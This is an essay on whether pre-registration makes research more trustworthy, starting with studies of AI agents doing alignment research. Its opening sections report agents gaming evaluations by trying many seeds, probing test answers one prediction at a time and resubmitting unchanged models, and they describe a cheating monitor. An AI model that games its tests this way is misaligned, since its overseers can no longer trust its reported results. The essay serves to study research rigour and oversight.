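AI agents have begun to do alignment research, and they can try far more versions of an experiment than a person can. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine agents working on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

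The agents could not see the answers to the test set that produced those scores, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some found the correct answer to individual test questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

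The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and results on other data are more informative. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. A trial of one method on the company's production models produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, separated the data more carefully. Teams of five agents tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. The researchers then had three kinds of evidence:

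| Evidence | Role in choosing the method |
|---|---|
| Three to five target benchmarks per failure | The agents optimised their scores on these |
| One held-out benchmark per failure | The agents never saw it, but the researchers used it to choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another | None |

The Petri results therefore came from tests that neither the agents nor the researchers had used to choose a method. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The held-out benchmarks also provide one clean comparison. For all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the target benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

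Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that, on the target benchmarks for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues note that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best would score about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. With four benchmarks of 200 questions each and an original score of 50%, that is roughly five to ten percentage points of the gap, far too little to explain the 65-point difference. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not revise them.

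In a further experiment, an agent created training data that raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The 65% is less trustworthy than the Petri results in the main experiment because the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, and the figure was the best of more than 50 attempts.

The study also used something close to pre-registration. Before training a model, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, without results. The system froze the text, and a monitor checked that the code matched it. Human researchers rarely have anyone check their code against their plan before they start. But the agents did not have to predict a result, and freezing 150 plans does not correct for reporting the best result. The system did record every attempt, so readers at least know how many there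 were.

Another monitor looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Human researchers would usually leave no record of such reruns. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. The true number may be higher, since the monitor could only count the cheating it detected.

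The researchers fixed their rule in advance, but it could miss large drops in ability. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the original model's interval. On the instruction-following test, which used 200 prompts, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every method passed. If training had no effect on this ability and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, because the methods were tested on the same prompts and some started from the same model, but the pattern still suggests a real loss that the rule was too weak to catch.

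These safeguards work only where a benchmark can measure success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with judgments that nobody can check directly, such as how much can be inferred from a good benchmark score about a much more capable model. It argues that agents trained to win human approval will make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice, and that agents built from the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, looked for cheating, and ran and graded the Petri audits. Ten successes under that arrangement are weaker evidence than ten from independent teams, even if every plan was fixed beforehand.

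## Whether pre-registration works, and the case against it

Pre-registration takes time, which is only worth spending if it makes findings more trustworthy. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have been registering studies long enough for others to check whether it does. Those checking usually compare how often registered and unregistered studies report the result the researchers hoped for. If pre-registration stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives that result, registered studies should report it less often.

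### Registered and unregistered studies compared

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) made this comparison for heart trials funded by a US government institute. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at registered reports, and *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) looked at ordinary pre-registration. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) covered sports science, and *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covered research linking brain measurements to psychological traits.

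| Field | What counts as success | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials | Benefit on the main outcome | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Psychology, registered reports | First hypothesis supported | 44% of 71 papers | 96% of 152 papers |
| Psychology, ordinary pre-registration | Average share of positive results per study | 69% (193 studies) | 68% (193 studies) |
| Sports science | Hypothesis fully supported | 61 of 134 (46%) | 608 of 1,072 (57%) |
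| Brain research | At least one significant link | 21 of 26 (81%) | 475 of 489 (97%) |

The gap is about 50 points for heart trials and registered reports, and 11 to 16 points for sports science and brain research. Ordinary pre-registration in psychology shows no gap.

The heart trials are the most striking case, but every unregistered trial came out before 2000 and every registered one in 2000 or later. Anything else that changed around then could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival instead of a placebo, but they could not rule out that ordinary care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add. They say their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

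A change in what the trials measured is only a weak explanation for the drop. In their list, about half of the early trials measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, while most later ones counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. But the drop is just as steep among trials that counted deaths or events, with roughly 7 of 14 early trials showing a benefit, against 1 of 21 later ones.

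The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the registered trials themselves. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, about half of them could have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000. Earlier investigators could have chosen their outcomes this way, but this evidence doesn't show that they did.

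Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. According to their list, 18 of the 25 trials received their first funding before that registry opened in 2000, so many of them must have registered after the trial was under way. Registering late may still have fixed the main outcome before anyone saw the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before data collection.

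### Explaining the psychology results

Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports show fewer positive results because of less publication bias, fewer type I errors, or both. Their comparison cannot separate the two, because a journal that accepts a registered report also commits to publishing it if the results are negative. Authors may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

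Still, the 96% success rate in ordinary papers is suspicious even without a comparison group. Bennett and colleagues point out that if studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers whose hypotheses were all correct would succeed only 80% of the time. Some failed studies must be going unpublished, or some failed analyses unreported. Ordinary pre-registration does little about unpublished studies.

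van den Akker and colleagues left out registered reports and matched each pre-registered study with an unregistered one from the same year that cited similar work. Their finding of no difference is weaker evidence against pre-registration than it looks. Their 99% confidence interval is wide enough that, with 68% of unregistered results positive, the registered figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 79%. They also scored the two groups differently. For registered studies they took one result per registered hypothesis, but for the others they counted every result not labelled as exploratory or as a check. That takes in many minor results, which probably lowered the unregistered figure.

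They did find that pre-registered studies were more careful in other ways: 55% included a power analysis, against 23% of unregistered studies, and the median sample was 216 instead of 116. Vaccaro cites work by van den Akker and colleagues, among others, as early evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but in this comparison neither effect sizes nor the share of null results differed significantly.

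### What economists found about detailed plans

Economics offers a useful test of what makes registration work, because its main registry lets researchers register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials for *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* Among other things, they checked whether suspiciously many results fell just on the significant side of the usual thresholds, as happens when researchers adjust an analysis until the result is significant.

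Of the 83 registered papers, 44 had an analysis plan and 39 did not. Registration by itself made no detectable difference to signs that results had been adjusted or selectively published around the 5% significance threshold, but papers with a plan showed fewer of these signs. We would expect this if the benefit comes from fixing the analysis in advance and not just the prediction.

But the economists who wrote plans chose to do so, and they may have been more careful researchers anyway. The same problem affects all the comparisons between studies. Van den Akker and colleagues note that people who pre-register may be more junior or more conscientious than those who don't. A funder could avoid this problem by requiring detailed plans from a random half of its grant-holders.

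Such an experiment would also need a more informative outcome than the share of successes, such as whether other teams get the same results when they repeat the work. A careless study with a poor measure often finds nothing, so a fall in successes does not prove that the remaining ones are true.

### A retracted paper about rigour

In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues seemed to have done this. Four laboratories had spent six years making new discoveries in social and behavioural science, testing them with large samples and registered plans, and repeating one another's experiments. Across 16 discoveries, the effects in the independent repeats averaged 97% of their size in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director Brian Nosek was one of the researchers, announced the result in *The reforms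 are working*.

The paper stated that "all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered". Bak-Coleman and Devezer showed in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that this was untrue of the main analysis. The original researchers had planned to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them. They found no support for that idea, moved most of that analysis to the supplement, and built the paper around replicability instead.

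Jessica (2023), in *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, a post on Gelman's statistics blog, reports that the registered files included two analysis plans, from 2018 and 2019, and that neither appeared to cover the main analysis. The files with the main results arrived about a year after the second plan. This left the researchers free to decide what counted as a successful replication. They counted any repeat that was significant in the predicted direction, even if it disagreed with the confirmatory test, and included laboratories' repeats of their own discoveries.

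The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Its notice cited, among other things, the missing registration and the selection of outcome measures "with knowledge of the data". Jessica (2024), who reviewed the paper for that investigation, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that she could find registrations for only a handful of the pilot studies, although the paper said that the pilots were registered too.

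The retraction shows that a claim of pre-registration can get through peer review when the plan doesn't support it, even in a paper by leading advocates of the practice. It doesn't show that registration and large samples are useless, and the 16 discoveries may well be sound. Critics eventually caught the problem because they could open dated public files and see what was missing, which they could not have done if the researchers had registered nothing.

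### How often plans are vague or ignored

*Comparing dream to reality*, a paper by psychologists, started with 38 pre-registration plans but dropped 11, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing. Six of those seven plans included no statistical analysis. Among the 27 that could be checked, 13 studies had undisclosed changes to the analysis and 12 had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data.

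More recent checks are not much more encouraging. Bennett and colleagues looked at 134 registered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis, and found that 93 had registered a different hypothesis or none at all. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers checked had followed their plan or disclosed every change.

Part of the reason may be that researchers fear departing from a plan will make their study less credible. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, about 45% of researchers who had never pre-registered had this worry, and about 17% of those who had pre-registered said it had happened to them.

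### A plan cannot repair a weak theory

Aba Szollosi and colleagues made the best-known case against pre-registration in a 2020 article whose draft title was "Preregistration is redundant, at best". They argue in the published version, *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If someone guesses an experiment's outcome at random and is right, registering the guess beforehand does not make it a good theory. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead people to better theories.

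The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered the draft line by line in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* on Bayesian Spectacles. He agrees that a plan does not make up for a weak theory, but says its purpose is to stop researchers from unwittingly bending the analysis towards the answer they want. A strong enough theory might do that by dictating the analysis, but he doubts that anyone can name a theory in psychology that leaves no room for alternative analyses.

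Both sides are describing a real problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers test 100 oversight protocols, of which 20 work, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a protocol that works. With a 5% false-positive rate, they can expect to report 16 real successes and four false ones. If they make their choices after seeing the data, and the false-positive rate rises to the 60.7% that Simmons and colleagues found in their worst simulation, they can expect about 49 false successes. Even if they detected all 20 protocols that work, only 29% of their reported successes would be real.

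Now suppose that the theory is poor, so only 20 protocols in 1,000 work, and everyone follows a perfect pre-registered plan. They will report 16 real successes and 49 false ones, so only 25% of the successes will be real. Bad theory can therefore do as much damage as flexible analysis, and pre-registration only helps with flexible analysis.

This objection applies to Ought's film-review experiment, where no registered threshold could have exposed flaws that the judges could not see. It matters even more for a study meant to support a safety claim, such as a developer's claim that its reviewers can catch a model's false statements. Even a flawless plan would not show that reviewers who catch mistakes in film reviews can also catch a more capable system that is trying to deceive them, so the developer would need a separate argument for that.

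The choice of measure raises the same difficulty. Pre-registering accuracy as their measure stopped Recchia and colleagues from switching to a more flattering one, but the judges could still have raised their average accuracy by always agreeing with the model.

### Exploration in a young field

Pre-registration might also discourage the open-ended work that produces new ideas. In the survey of psychologists, 54% of those who had never pre-registered were concerned about losing flexibility. Scalable oversight is a young field, and nobody knew in 2019 which percentile would suit arguments judged one step at a time. Emergent misalignment surprised even the experts who tried to predict it, so researchers allowed to test only registered hypotheses would have been unlikely to find it.

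No serious advocate proposes such a rule, and researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory. Rubin objects that statisticians and philosophers have no agreed formal definition of the difference between confirmatory and exploratory analysis. That is a reasonable complaint about the labels, but readers don't need them if the researchers state which analyses they chose before seeing the data and how many others they tried.

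Some evidence also suggests that registered work need not be unoriginal. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. However, the study covers only published papers, so it can't measure how many unusual ideas researchers abandoned because the format didn't suit them.

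This is the strongest objection to pre-registering Ought's experiment. Ought was still looking for a way of combining judgments that worked, so a full plan would have been excessive, though naming one default setting in advance would have taken almost no effort. The objection is weak for a safety claim, because the exploring should be over by the time a developer relies on an oversight method to decide whether to release a model.

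### Plans written after the data

A time stamp proves when somebody posted a plan, but not what data they had already seen. Brodeur and colleagues posted their plan after collecting the test results but, they say, before analysing them. Because they can't prove that they hadn't started the analysis, they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory.

Pre-registration was designed mainly to protect honest researchers from fooling themselves, and it does that even if dishonest researchers can cheat. Experiments with people also leave records that are hard to fake, such as the dates when a recruitment website paid the participants. Registered reports make cheating harder still, because reviewers can ask for changes to the design, and anyone who had already run the experiment secretly would then have data from the wrong design.

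Ought deserves little criticism here, since it was open about when it chose its settings. But a developer testing its own model may have a lot of money at stake, so for a safety claim it would be better for an outside group to write the test questions, collect the data and withhold the answers until the developer has committed to an analysis.

### Analyses that have to depend on the data

Sometimes researchers cannot know the right analysis until they see the data. Judges may disagree more than expected, or a statistical model may fail to converge. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* concludes that registering a plan does not ensure statistical rigour and that not registering one does not compromise it. This is mathematically correct, because an analysis that depends on the data is valid if the calculation accounts for that dependence, and a registered analysis is invalid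 if its assumptions are false.

Rubin concludes in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Popperian Severity* (2024) that registration does not help readers judge how severe a test was if researchers are allowed to depart from their plans. This seems too strong, because when Recchia and colleagues had to simplify their models, readers could see which version came first and compare the two.

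When researchers can't foresee a problem and write a rule for it, Wagenmakers recommends blind analysis, which is common in astrophysics. Analysts settle on a method using data in which someone has hidden or scrambled the information that would reveal the result, and only then see the real data.

Blind analysis would suit oversight experiments well. An analyst could study all the judges' credences without knowing which claims were true, notice that one sceptic often disagreed with everyone else, and choose a percentile and threshold with that in mind. If the judges had no ability, the labels "true" and "false" would be unrelated to the credences, so the chosen setting would still give an average Youden's J of zero. The analyst would also have to work without the text of the claims, since anyone who reads them may guess which are true.

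Ought could have done this with the data it had, and so adapted to a new design without inflating the result. A study supporting a safety claim could register a default threshold and allow changes only while the labels are hidden. The practice is rare elsewhere. None of the 515 papers in *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reported using it.

### Pre-registration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried pre-registration, but it has not become routine. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. As with registered reports, reviewers judged proposals before researchers ran the experiments. The workshops led to published collections of papers and showed that the format could work in machine learning.

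In 2021, Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed pre-registration for research on language processing and drew up questions for authors to answer in advance. Anders Søgaard and colleagues discussed the arguments for and against it in 2023. One of their concerns was that people might register ideas just to claim them first.

These efforts did not make registration standard. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vaccaro still called on conferences, journals and funders to make it standard. By then, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals in other disciplines offered registered reports.

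One reason for the difference is that machine learning already used separate test sets to guard against choosing a method after seeing the results. But Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments on models have no test set to hold back, because the experiment is the evaluation. Oversight experiments with human judges also have none unless the researchers set some claims aside.

Experience in economics suggests that a conference would achieve little by requiring registration without an analysis plan. The American Economic Association's journals require registration for every randomised trial submitted to them but leave the analysis plan optional, and only about half of the researchers who use the association's registry include one. Brodeur and colleagues recommend making plans compulsory and setting minimum standards for their detail. They also warn that compulsory plans may be less useful,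 since researchers who have to write one may take less care than those who choose to.
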